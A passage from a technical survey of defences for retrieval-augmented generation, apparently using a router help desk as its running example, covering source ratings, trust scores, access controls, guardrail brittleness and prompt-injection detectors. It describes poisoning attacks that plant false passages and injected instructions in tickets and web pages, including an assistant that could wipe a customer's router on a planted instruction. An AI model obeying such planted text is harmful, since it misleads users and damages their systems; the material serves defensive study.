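| ShieldRAG | 0.00 | 29.70 | 3.21 | 52.48 |

On Natural Questions, the poisoned passages had pushed most of the correct ones out of the top five, and removing the poisoned passages brought the correct ones back. With the small model Llama-3-8B, average accuracy over four question sets fell from 42.2% to 9.4% under attack and returned to 42.1% with ShieldRAG.

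The comparison favours ShieldRAG because it targets toxic and harmful text, whereas TrustRAG, which groups similar retrieved passages and removes suspicious groups, was built against false claims. A polite page that gives the wrong return period isn't toxic, so there is little reason to expect s(d) to catch it. Both attacks were also published before ShieldRAG, so they weren't designed to fool its scorer. The zeros may also depend on training details. In a separate test of the top-ranked result, 1.8% of queries returned a poisoned passage when the system had 6,000 labelled examples, but 5.7% did when it had 10,000.

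### Rating the source

A source rating can help where the text looks harmless. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a very simple version:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(source).

This λ is a rating between 0 and 1, unlike the λ in ShieldRAG. They set the ratings by hand for health information, with 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

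The table applies the same formula to invented figures for the help desk, where a customer has asked about returning an opened router. In the first case, an attacker has planted a false ticket. In the second, the ticket is genuine and correct, but the attacker has used a stolen staff account to post a false page on the company wiki.

| Case | Passage | Similarity | Rating | Score | Old rank | New rank |
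|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False ticket | Planted ticket | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.344 | 1 | 3 |
| False ticket | Official policy | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.741 | 2 | 1 |
| False ticket | Router manual | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.540 | 3 | 2 |
| Stolen account | Correct ticket | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.336 | 1 | 3 |
| Stolen account | False wiki page | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.760 | 2 | 1 |
| Stolen account | Official policy | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.741 | 3 | 2 |

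If the model receives only the top two passages, the rating keeps the planted ticket out of them in the first case. In the second case, the rating moves the false page to the top and removes a correct answer.

The experiment was small, with 120 documents and ten questions. Ratings raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. Since ratings don't depend on a document's topic, the relevant documents presumably came mostly from highly rated sources. Ten of the documents were false, and all ten had low ratings. They still took 14 of the 50 retrieved places, compared with 16 without ratings, and on two questions they took more places with ratings than without. That is a weak result, given that every false document was labeled accurately. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that an attacker could claim a better source and avoid the penalty.

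Ratings also have to be applied before the final passages are chosen if they are to change which passages the model receives. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon therefore fetched 15 candidates for every five they kept. Mohanty and colleagues apply their source ratings after the top-k has been chosen, and note that applying them during retrieval would directly reduce the poison fraction. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, planted texts filled every retrieved place on one question set, so reordering those passages could not have helped. One way to apply ratings across the whole store is to multiply each stored vector by its source's rating, since ⟨h_q, λh_d⟩ = λ⟨h_q, h_d⟩, but changing a rating then means rewriting every vector from that source.

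### How much weight a rating should have

A small penalty may have no effect, while a large one can turn a weight into a filter. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found both problems in a memory store for AI agents, which ranks its entries in much the same way as a RAG system ranks passages. The score includes w_s times an entry's similarity to the question and w_t times the trust rating of the channel it came through. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry outranks a trusted one when its lead in similarity is greater than

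w_t × (difference in trust) / w_s.

With the default weights, this margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. Planted false statements had a similarity lead of 0.32, so the penalty was too small to stop them. They made up 1.2% of the store and reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%. With the default weights switched on, accuracy was 31.7%, and the difference from 30.0% could easily be chance.

Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. But in another test, with no attack, the true answers came through an untrusted channel. The heavier penalty removed them from the results for all 120 questions, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. A help desk could lose useful material in the same way, since a customer's ticket may contain the only known fix for a fault.

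Karunanidhi concludes that no additive weight would work in that store and suggests capping the number of places that untrusted entries may take. The experiments covered only two settings, so the conclusion about the settings between them rests on the arithmetic. Nobody has tested the cap there either. A help desk that allows one ticket among five passages would limit the poison fraction from tickets to 20% and still let a useful ticket through, although the one ticket allowed could be a planted one.

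### Estimating ratings instead of setting them by hand

Hand-set ratings are guesses, and an operator with hundreds of sources may not know enough to make them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate ratings by comparing sources with one another before the system goes live. Their method, RA-RAG, takes a set of test questions and has a language model answer each one from each source separately. It then repeats two steps until the ratings settle:

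1. For each question, the sources vote on the answer, with source i's vote carrying weight vᵢ. All the weights start at 1.
2. For each source, the system computes ŵᵢ, the share of its answers that agreed with the winning ones, and sets vᵢ = Nŵᵢ − 1, where N is the number of sources. Replies of "I don't know" do not count.

A source that agrees with the winner only one time in N gets no weight, and a worse one gets negative weight.

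At query time, RA-RAG checks sources in order of reliability, starting with the highest, and stops once it has found four with relevant information. It then takes a weighted vote among those four. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television series returned. Two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 gave November 2018, and one at 0.89 gave the correct date, November 2017. A simple majority vote would have chosen 2018. With the six sources in the example, the formula gives the wrong date a total weight of about 1.5 and the right one 4.3.

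With 1,000 sources, stopping early reduced the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.7, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, close to the 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 from human fact-checking. But public figures attract a lot of independent reporting, while a company's return policy may have only one authoritative source and nothing to compare it with. The first vote also treats all sources equally, so a large group repeating the same false claims could earn high ratings. And if someone hacks a reliable account, it keeps its old rating until the operator runs the estimate again.

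Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, rate individual documents and use feedback from people. Their system links documents that support or contradict one another, or that share a source, and chooses a trust score τ between 0 and 1 for each document by minimising

Σ wᵢⱼ(τᵢ − τⱼ)² + Σ wᵢⱼ(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² + Σ (τᵢ − yᵢ)².

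The first sum pulls together the two scores in each supporting or same-source pair. The second pushes the two scores in each contradictory pair to add up to 1. The third pulls the scores of documents with feedback towards a value y, which is close to 1 for reliable documents and close to 0 for unreliable ones. The weights w reflect confidence in each link.

This works well for the false refund policy. The contradiction between the two policy pages adds no penalty whether their scores are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. Once a staff member confirms one page, its score rises and the scores of the other page and any documents that support it fall, all before a customer asks about refunds.

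Li and Chen used the trust scores as both a weight and a label. They ranked passages by 0.6 times trust plus 0.4 times similarity, listed each passage's trust score in the prompt, and told the model to rely more on passages with higher scores. They tested the two uses separately and together on web search questions, half of which had planted false documents. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system answered 28% of the questions correctly without trust scores, 35% with labels alone, 41% with the weight alone and 46% with both. The weight raised the share of factual documents in the top five from 54% to 87%, and the labels apparently helped the model discount the false documents that remained. When the system added labels without first working out meaningful scores, accuracy was 27%.

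Li and Chen simulated feedback for 30% of the documents in these tests, which is an unusually large share. On two of the three question sets they also simulated the sources, putting true and false documents in separate groups, which makes the false ones easier to find. Without those source links, accuracy in a related test fell from 49% to 44%, still above the 31% of an ordinary system. Comparing every pair of documents took 10 to 18 minutes for about 1,000 documents. At the same speed per pair, the help desk's 10,000 passages would take roughly a day.

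### Using search rank as a rating

A web page's search rank can serve as a rough source rating. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that rank is evidence of a page's reliability because search engine companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate results. Some of the signals used to set the rank, such as links to the page, exist before anyone searches.

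ReliabilityRAG has the language model answer from each page separately, and a second model checks the answers for contradictions. The language model then writes the final answer from the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, the system uses the one with higher-ranked pages. For example, if pages 1, 2 and 3 agree, and so do pages 1, 2 and 5, it uses 1, 2 and 3.

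The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the attacker controls at most a fifth of the k retrieved pages, leaving m honest ones. Let ε₁ be the chance that the contradiction detector reports a conflict between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses a conflict between an honest answer and a malicious one. If

ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

for some small constants μ (below ½) and δ (below 1), where e is about 2.718, then the chance of keeping any malicious page shrinks exponentially as k grows.

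The first condition is strict, requiring ε₁ to be below 1/16, or about 6%, when two of ten pages are malicious. The detector that Shen and colleagues used is right about 91% of the time on a standard test, but that figure does not measure ε₁ or show that the condition holds. The theorem also applies only when k is large enough, and it gives no probability for ten pages, so the experiments are a better guide to ordinary use.

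In one test, a single page out of ten contained an injected instruction, and the language model was GPT-4o-mini. On Natural Questions, an undefended system's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 31.2% when the malicious page was ranked first and to 41.0% when it was ranked tenth. With ReliabilityRAG, accuracy was 66.0% without an attack, 59.6% with the malicious page ranked first and 65.4% with it ranked tenth.

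For longer lists, the system draws small samples of pages and gives each page 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. In the tests with 50 pages, it drew 20 pairs for each question. The top page would appear about four times per question, and the last page about once in every 43 questions. As these odds suggest, an attack on the last page left accuracy unchanged at 68.6%, while an attack on the first reduced it to 60.8%.

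The help desk could not use this idea unchanged, because its vector search ranks passages by similarity, which an attacker can influence through a document's wording. Shen and colleagues' sampling method also accepts explicit reliability scores, so the help desk could use its source ratings as the weights.

### Applying permissions

The usual way to protect documents such as the salary file is to copy each one's access control list (ACL), which names the people and groups allowed to open it, into the index. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes a service that does this for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. It copies permissions for whole sites, libraries and individual files, and records who belongs to each group, including groups inside other groups. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a similar design, in which operators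 must supply the permissions themselves if the data source has no built-in access model that the indexer can read.

At query time, the application passes the user's identity to the search service. If I(u) is the set containing user u and all of that user's groups, the service may return document d only when

I(u) ∩ Allow(d) ≠ ∅ and I(u) ∩ Deny(d) = ∅.

A user can read a document only if the user or one of the user's groups is on its allowed list, and neither the user nor any of those groups is on its denied list. A payroll officer can therefore belong to a group that may read salary files and still be barred from one of them.

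For several sources, including SharePoint and Google Drive, the AWS service also checks in the original system whether the user still has access, in case permissions have changed since they were last copied. If that check fails or takes too long, the service withholds the document. But AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* warns operators not to treat the feature as a security boundary, because the service filters by whatever email address the application sends and does not verify who the user is. If the help desk let customers type in an address without logging in, a customer could enter the payroll officer's address and search the salary files.

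It also matters where the filter is applied. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares filtering within the search, keeping restricted documents in a separate part of the index, and filtering after retrieval. It rates the last as insufficient on its own, because the store has already released the forbidden passages and a single failure would let them reach the model. Late filtering can also make answers worse. If four of the top five passages are forbidden, the model receives only one, whereas a filter within the search would have found the five best permitted passages. For the help desk, a separate index for personnel files would be safer still, since customers' queries would never search it. Separate indexes become awkward when many groups share documents in different combinations, because the operator has to keep several copies.

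*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection research, cites an experiment in which enforcing permissions inside the database reduced leaks between customers' data from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. This is weak evidence because the difference is only about two leaks. A better argument for early filtering is that the model cannot reveal a passage it never receives. Early filtering depends on accurate permission records, and systems that must guess permissions from the wording of a query do worse. In another experiment in the survey, a confidentiality filter's recall fell to 74% when users did not name the project they were asking about.

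Filtering after the model has written its answer is too late. If the model has read the salary file and a customer asks whether the support manager earns more than the technicians, it might reply, "Yes, by about a third." That reply contains no name, salary or account number for a redaction program to find, yet it reveals information from the file. To block it, a filter would need the file's contents and a way to work out what the customer could infer from the answer. *Permit* (2026), which proposes controlling permissions inside the model, argues that neither filtering documents nor redacting answers gives much assurance about how the model uses what it has read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes newer designs that check permissions again just before the retrieved text enters the prompt, the last point at which the system can withhold the whole passage.

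## Screening the query, the retrieved passages and live content

Stored scores and permissions can't settle a check that depends on the user's question, and a web page that the system fetched a second ago has no stored score. The system has to run these remaining checks while the user waits. For the help desk, a sensible order would be:

1. Check the question itself, for example for a harmful request or an attempt to override the system's instructions.
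2. Retrieve passages from the knowledge base and fetch any live content.
3. Give the live content the document checks that stored passages had at upload.
4. Run a detector on each passage together with the question.
5. Drop the suspect passages, or clean them by removing only the suspect sentences.
6. Join the remaining text to the question and send this prompt to the language model.

Dropping a passage is safer than cleaning it, but loses its harmless content too. Cleaning keeps the rest of the passage, but it can leave part of an attack behind or, as in the biscuit recipe, delete harmless steps. Dropping a passage also leaves a gap in the prompt. To fill that gap without a second round of checks, the system has to check more candidates at the start than the prompt will hold.

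### Checking the question by itself

Many systems check questions and answers with a guardrail model, a language model that labels them safe or unsafe. Showing this model the retrieved passages too makes its verdicts less reliable. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, gave five such models 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless passages from Wikipedia. The passages did not make the questions less harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average, 10.9% of them changed, ranging from 3% to 24% across the models. In 72% of those changes, a model that had correctly flagged a question now accepted it.

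A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and randomly chosen passages also caused them. For harmless questions, about 14% of verdicts changed, but only a third of those changes were for the worse. Harmless text seems to make the models more likely to answer "safe", which corrects some false alarms but also makes them miss some real problems.

She and her colleagues tried two remedies. Longer reasoning, which they could test properly on only one model, reduced the changes by about half a percentage point. Telling the models to ignore the passages reduced the changes in three of the five models, but in four of the five a larger share of the remaining changes were for the worse. The simplest solution is to check the question before adding any passages to it.

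The same problem affects checks on answers. When the guardrail models judged an answer with the retrieved passages as well as the question, 8.4% of their verdicts changed. She and colleagues examined 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse. A check on whether an answer is harmful can therefore leave the passages out, but a check on whether the passages support the answer needs them.

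An answer can be unsafe even when nothing is wrong with the retrieved passages. According to She et al., *RAG LLMs are not safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that retrieval often makes language models less safe even when the document collection is secure. A likely reason is that developers usually do safety training without retrieved documents in the prompt. A passage detector can't remove this risk, because there is no bad passage to find. The help desk would also need to check the answers and test its model's safety with passages in the prompt.

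### One instruction, two questions

Unlike a question, a passage can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on what the user asked. Suppose a customer asks, "How do I restore the factory settings?" and a retrieved passage contains the sentence "Delete the saved configuration and restart the router." The sentence answers the question correctly, so the system should not remove it.

Suppose the company also has an assistant for technicians, which can operate routers remotely. A technician asks it to summarise the open support tickets, and one ticket contains the same sentence. If the assistant obeys the sentence, it wipes a customer's settings, although the task doesn't call for deleting anything. A detector that receives only the sentence has to classify it the same way in both cases, while one that also receives the user's question can compare the action with the task.

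The question does not always show whether a sentence is a planted instruction. The customer may have been quoting advice from an earlier call, in which case the sentence belongs in the summary. The detector also has to distinguish a sentence addressed to the assistant from one that is merely reported, and the surrounding text may be the only evidence. An attacker can also write an instruction that fits the question. For example, a planted reset guide that tells customers to switch off the router's password is highly relevant to a question about resetting.

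### A detector that receives both

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) presents nokast-secureRAG, a detector that receives the question and the retrieved text together. A 35-billion-parameter language model wrote 5,233 examples, each pairing a question with some text and labelled safe, suspicious or malicious. In the attacks, the instruction was always in the text and never in the question. A larger model from another family then labelled every example without seeing the original label, and the two models agreed on 95% of them. Rai used the examples on which they agreed to train the detector, which has about 0.5 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a company's own machine. The detector writes a short explanation before giving its label.

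Rai compared it with other detectors on 659 examples held out from training. Another test used 120 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same imperative sentence, which was legitimate documentation in one and an attack in the other.

| Detector | What it received | Recall | False positive rate | Pairs with both texts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed search patterns | Text | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
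| Llama Guard 3 1B | Text | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | Text | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Text | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| nokast-secureRAG | Text, with the question left blank | 98.7% | 3.8% | – |
| nokast-secureRAG | Question and text | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% of the attacks but also flagged 69% of the harmless texts, many of them ordinary instructions. If its errors on different passages were independent, five harmless passages retrieved for a question would all pass the screen about 0.3% of the time.

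The last two rows are the best evidence on whether the question helps the detector, and the difference is small. Including the question led to about four fewer false alarms among 342 harmless examples and two more attacks caught among 311 malicious ones. The false positive rate without the question, 3.8%, is inside the 95% confidence interval that Rai gives for the rate with it, 1.4% to 4.9%. Most of the attacks were apparently recognisable from the text alone. The detector caught none of them when it received only the question, so screening questions offers no protection against planted text.

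Rai treats the paired test as the main evidence for using the question. The two texts in a pair share one sentence, but the text around it differs, so a detector can sometimes tell them apart without the question, as ProtectAI's detector did for more than half the pairs. Rai would have had to repeat the paired test with the questions left blank to isolate their value. The masking experiment covered the general test set and did not give a separate result for the pairs. The 75% result is therefore good evidence that a detector can use context, but weaker evidence that the question is the part of the context that matters.

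The training and test examples also came from the same generator. Rai checked for near-copies and found none, and about 80% of the four-word sequences in the malicious test texts did not appear in the malicious training texts. But the same attack phrases appear in both sets, inserted into different documents. The detector may have learned this generator's way of writing attacks, and Rai presents the main results as applying only to similar data.

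In the only test on outside data, Rai gave the detector 300 false passages from the PoisonedRAG attack, and it caught only two (0.7%). The same model had caught 14.3% before training. Rai argues that these passages fall outside the detector's purpose because they contain false claims but no instructions. That is fair, but "poisoning" was one of the attack types in the training data, so an operator could easily expect the detector to catch them.

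### The same detectors on other data

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a detector's results can depend on the test data. Liu tested fifteen detectors on the outputs of software tools, which AI agents receive as live content during a task. The harmless outputs came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two public tests for agents that include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without an attack or a language model, so every output was known to be harmless. To produce the malicious outputs, Liu planted instructions in the data, ran the calls again and marked every output that changed.

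The table shows six of the detectors. For the last three columns, Liu set each detector's threshold to allow 1% false positives. BIPIA is an older test that plants instructions in emails, tables and answers about code.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
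| JasperLS | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

In Rai's comparison, ProtectAI v2 caught 88.8% of attacks and flagged 7.0% of harmless texts. In Liu's tests, it flagged up to 66.9% of harmless outputs, and it caught very few attacks once the threshold was set to keep false alarms at 1%. Nobody has run nokast-secureRAG through Liu's tests, but the difference between ProtectAI v2's results is a good reason not to expect nokast-secureRAG's 99.4% to hold elsewhere.

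PIGuard's published training data explains some of the pattern. It contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, and PIGuard leads on BIPIA. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs with one of the other nine, so training on an instruction as a short prompt did not help it detect the same instruction in a tool output. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent tests, and Liu found none of the tests' attacks in the Horizon-Labs training sources that he or she searched. Its developers had trained it on inputs of the same general form, with instructions planted in tool responses and documents.

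False alarms also accumulate over a task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, but 59.8% of tasks contained at least one flagged output and would have stopped. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to one harmless message confirming that a password had been updated. Many false alarms come from formatting. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and left only their values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before.

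Liu also tested whether including the user's request improves detection. Sheltron has an input field for the user's goal, though its documentation does not describe using it for detection. With this field filled in, Sheltron flagged 26.0% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs instead of 10.6%, and 69.7% of the harmless τ-bench outputs instead of 4.4%, probably because its developers had not trained it to use the field this way. Two general language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, handled the request better and caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent tests at a 1% false positive rate. The best dedicated detectors caught more without being given the request.

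One of those language models caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that change how an assistant answers the user's own question, for example by making it reply in code. Liu had asked the models whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not requested, and an altered answer to the user's question does not clearly fit that description. Liu tried only one prompt, and a different one might do better. The user's question evidently helps only a detector trained or prompted to use it properly.

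All the attacks in this study were fixed in advance, and the agent environments were simulated, so the detection rates are probably higher than an operator would see against a determined attacker. The false positive rates are more likely to hold in other settings, because detectors ranked fairly similarly on the two agent tests for false alarms but not for catching attacks. The help desk can run a detector on its own saved tool outputs to measure false alarms before going live.

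### How densely a passage matches the question

None of these detectors is designed for passages that contain false claims but no instructions. A planted text tends to contain many words from the question and from the attacker's wrong answer, because it must both rank highly and lead the model to that answer. FilterRAG, the method by Edemacu and colleagues described earlier, measures the density of these words in each passage, using a small model's trial answer in place of the attacker's. It discards every passage whose density reaches a threshold, normally 0.2.

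A second model compares the words' meanings and counts a similarity of 0.6 as a match, because an attacker could get around exact matching by using synonyms. When Edemacu and colleagues accepted only perfect matches, 41.5% of the passages that reached the language model were planted, compared with 6.5% at the normal setting.

The table shows the effect of the density threshold on one of the three question sets, with GPT-4 writing the answers.

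| Setting | Planted share of passages used | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0% | 5.0% | 85.1% |
| Attack, no filter | 82.5% | 82.4% | 17.3% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 62.4% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 6.5% | 9.0% | 84.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 23.0% | 20.0% | 76.4% |
| Threshold 0.4 | 54.0% | 32.0% | 46.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76.5% | 54.0% | 28.0% |

A low threshold discards good passages along with the planted ones, and a high threshold lets the planted ones through. A threshold of 0.2 almost restored the original accuracy, but the useful range is narrow and may differ for other documents. A second version of the method replaces the threshold with a classifier trained on the density and three other measures, including perplexity. This version's accuracy on this set was slightly higher, at 84.9%.

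The measure can reject good answers at a help desk. Suppose that the knowledge base contains this FAQ entry: "Can I return an opened router? Yes, you can return an opened router within 30 days." The entry has 11 different words. If only "return", "opened", "router", "30" and "days" count as matches, it has eight matches, so its density is 8/11, or 0.73. FilterRAG would discard it because of this high density. It would keep a long, rambling policy page, even one with a false claim spread through it.

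The experiments were also easier than real use. For every question, Edemacu and colleagues had the system retrieve two planted passages and two good ones, then keep two. In the original PoisonedRAG tests, planted texts often took up every retrieved passage, so removing them would have left nothing to answer from. The filter was also tested only against PoisonedRAG, whose texts have exactly the property the filter measures. The researchers leave the analysis of its computational overhead to future work, but the method clearly has to run the small model once for every candidate passage after the question arrives.

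### Live content needs both kinds of check

By the time a stored passage reaches these detectors, the operator has compared its text with the visible page, removed hidden text and normalised its characters. A web page fetched to answer a customer's question has not been through these steps. If the system runs only the query-dependent detector on the page, the detector may receive hidden text with no sign that it was hidden, or a word split by a zero-width character. Live content therefore needs the document checks before the query-dependent check.

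Sanitising a page and normalising its characters take only milliseconds, so the system can do both during a query. Rendering a PDF and reading it with OCR is too slow for most customers. When a customer attaches a PDF, the help desk could run the quick structural scan first and render the file only if the scan finds a problem.

Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injected instructions on some 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, such as comments and metadata. Stripping out those parts would remove most of the injected instructions before any detector ran, but would leave the ones in text that human visitors can read.

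*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on detecting instructions in web pages. The study collected pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that a classifier or a list of search patterns had flagged as suspicious. A panel of three language models then checked 1.09 million distinct pages and found instructions meant to redirect an agent in only 5.3% of them. By the panel's standard, about 95% of the flagged pages were false alarms, which gives some idea of how many a broad filter can produce on the open web.

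Chen and colleagues kept the real instructions but rewrote the pages around them to protect privacy, so the test uses realistic copies instead of live pages. They added some pages from an older collection and made a clean copy of every page, which gave 38,675 pairs. Each page comes in four formats: HTML source code, Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links), an accessibility tree (a structured outline like the one a screen reader uses), and a screenshot.

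The table shows accuracy in each format, with the false positive rate in brackets. BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, that Chen and colleagues trained on some of the pairs. The others are general language models given a detection prompt.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3% (1.4%) | 93.2% (7.4%) | 93.1% (5.8%) | 93.4% (6.1%) |
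| GPT-6 Astra | 91.1% (14.3%) | 90.8% (15.1%) | 91.1% (13.8%) | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.0% (4.0%) | 86.9% (3.8%) | 86.3% (4.8%) | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.7% (45.9%) | 77.3% (33.3%) | 81.9% (26.4%) | 77.6% (28.1%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.5% (66.9%) | 62.9% (68.7%) | 63.2% (71.1%) | 65.2% (33.8%) |

Half of the test pages contained an attack, so recall can be calculated from the table. On HTML, Haiku caught about 98% of the attacks but flagged two-thirds of the clean pages. Opus caught only about 80% of the attacks but flagged just 4% of the clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, caught about 97% of the attacks but still flagged 14% of the clean pages.

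BrowseSafe-Guard did better than all of them, and Chen and colleagues describe it as substantially faster and cheaper than the frontier models. But like nokast-secureRAG, it was tested on the kind of data it was trained on. Its advantage was greatest on HTML, while GPT-6 Astra did about equally well in all three text formats. The source code may contain evidence that a trained detector can learn to use. Inserting the instructions into rewritten pages may also have left traces in the code that a real page would not have.

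Two features of the collection probably make the results look better than they would on live pages. An instruction from a live page was included only if the panel recognised it, so the least obtrusive ones may be missing. The instruction also had to appear in every format, including the screenshot, and the researchers moved it elsewhere on the page if it did not. Hidden instructions are therefore probably rarer in the test than on the web, and the test provides little evidence of how well a detector handles them.

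The choice of format affects which attacks a detector finds. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of the attacks in its best text format, but 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted. Checking every format would also produce more false alarms and take longer. At the least, a system should run the detector on the same format it gives the language model.

There is also a good argument for running a separate detector instead of relying on the language model to ignore attacks, since a model can evidently obey an attack that it is able to recognise. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models carry out ordinary tasks on the attacked pages, and separately asked the same models whether each page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model had followed an injected instruction, it flagged the page when asked directly.

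### When a detector gives no verdict

If a runtime detector takes too long, the system can let the unchecked text through or withhold it. Letting it through keeps the service running, but the protection then fails whenever the detector is overloaded. It may also give attackers a reason to write long or complicated pages that are slow to check. Withholding the text is safer but can leave a question unanswered.

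Timeouts could be common if the limit is tight. In Rai's fastest set-up, nokast-secureRAG took a median of 293 milliseconds for a single request, and 5% of requests took more than 370. Suppose the help desk sets its limit at 370 milliseconds and checks five passages separately. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least one check runs over is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Most of the delay comes from the explanation that the detector writes before its label. Rai suggests leaving out the explanation but has not tested this.

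When the system cannot check a text, the best response depends on what other information it has about that text. It can reasonably let through a manual page with a good source rating and a low stored injection score, and log a warning. Live content has no such record, so the system should withhold it and notify the customer that it could not check the page. The AWS permission service described earlier also withholds a document when its check takes too long.

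Some detectors finish in time but give no verdict. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify between 25% and 30% of the pages. Its false positive rate was 6.5% on the HTML pages it did classify, but treating every refusal as a flag raised the rate to 23.6%. When set to reason at length, GPT-oss-20B reached its token limit before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases, as She and colleagues found. How a system handles missing verdicts can therefore affect users as much as the detector's errors do.

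### Whether Amazon's guardrails check retrieved passages

An operator who buys a ready-made filter needs to know which of these texts it inspects. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models, offers configurable filters called guardrails. Published descriptions conflict on what these guardrails check in a RAG system.

AWS's *Knowledge Bases for Amazon Bedrock now lets you configure Guardrails* (2024) announced that guardrails could check the model's input and output. In a RAG system the input includes the retrieved passages, so a reader could conclude that guardrails check them too. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing guardrails in Knowledge Bases for Amazon Bedrock* (2024) supports that reading, as it describes a process that adds the passages to the question and then applies the guardrails before calling the model.

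AWS's RetrieveAndGenerate operation searches a knowledge base and writes an answer in a single request. According to the current AWS documentation page *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*, guardrails apply only to the input and the generated response, and are "not applied to the references retrieved from Knowledge Bases at runtime." An instruction planted in a support ticket would therefore reach the model without passing through the guardrail, which could act only if the resulting answer broke one of its rules.

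It is less clear whether guardrails screen retrieved passages in two newer features, managed knowledge bases and agentic retrieval. AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases* describes filters for model inputs and responses but doesn't mention retrieved passages. AWS's *AgenticRetrieveBedrockGuardrailConfiguration* describes a guardrail "applied during agentic retrieval" without specifying what text it inspects. An operator could test this by adding a harmless passage that breaks one of the guardrail's rules to a test knowledge base and checking whether the guardrail reacts.

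Bedrock also has a contextual grounding check, which compares the finished answer with the retrieved text and blocks the answer if the text does not support it. In the example in AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, it blocked an answer about quantum computing because the source data contained nothing on the subject. The check helps against invented answers, but it does not screen the passages themselves. It would not stop the false refund policy, because the planted page fully supports the wrong answer.

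AWS advises operators to filter possible prompt injections out of files that users upload to a knowledge base's data sources. This filtering covers stored documents but not live content. To also check retrieved passages along with the question, an operator can call Bedrock's Retrieve operation, which returns the passages without writing an answer, then run a detector on them and send the remaining text to the model in a second request.

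## Checking the retrieved passages against one another

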